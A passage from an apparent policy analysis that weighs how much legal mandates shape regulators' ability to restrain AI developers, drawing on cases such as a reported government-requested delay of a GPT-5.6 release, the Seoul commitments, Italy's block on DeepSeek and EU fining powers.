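The EEOC's retreat is the strongest evidence against the strong form of the mandate gap explanation, because Title VII had not changed. The export control letter is nearly as damaging, because officials who lacked a mandate over the danger used one written for another subject. Regulators had done the same with cryptocurrency. Devlin-Brown and colleagues recall that the SEC treated most cryptocurrencies as securities, while the commodities regulator compared trading in crypto options to trading in pork bellies. Congress had not given either agency a law for the new market.

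The weak form of the explanation holds up, partly because it predicts so little. It fits both agencies that use their mandates and agencies that don't. GPT-5.6 is the hardest case for it, because it shows that a government doesn't need a mandate to hold back a model. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the public release until July 9 at the government's request, with no known legal order.

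In defense of the weak form, a borrowed legal power probably backed the GPT-5.6 request, since OpenAI had just seen Commerce threaten Anthropic with criminal penalties. But that does not explain the Seoul commitments, which two governments got from companies on three continents without threatening anyone.

The cases better fit a narrower claim, that a mandate only moderately affects whether officials act but greatly affects what they can do when a company refuses. Italy's data protection authority could block DeepSeek when the company would not cooperate, and the European Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request for information. Britain's testers can only ask again, and the September accord between the White House and six companies has no penalty for breaking it. The export letter falls in between, because its penalties were heavy but its legal basis was doubtful.

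The narrower claim could also be wrong. It would be hard to defend if the Commission let OpenAI and Anthropic refuse its requests without fining them, or if developers kept delaying releases for years because an American official had asked them to.
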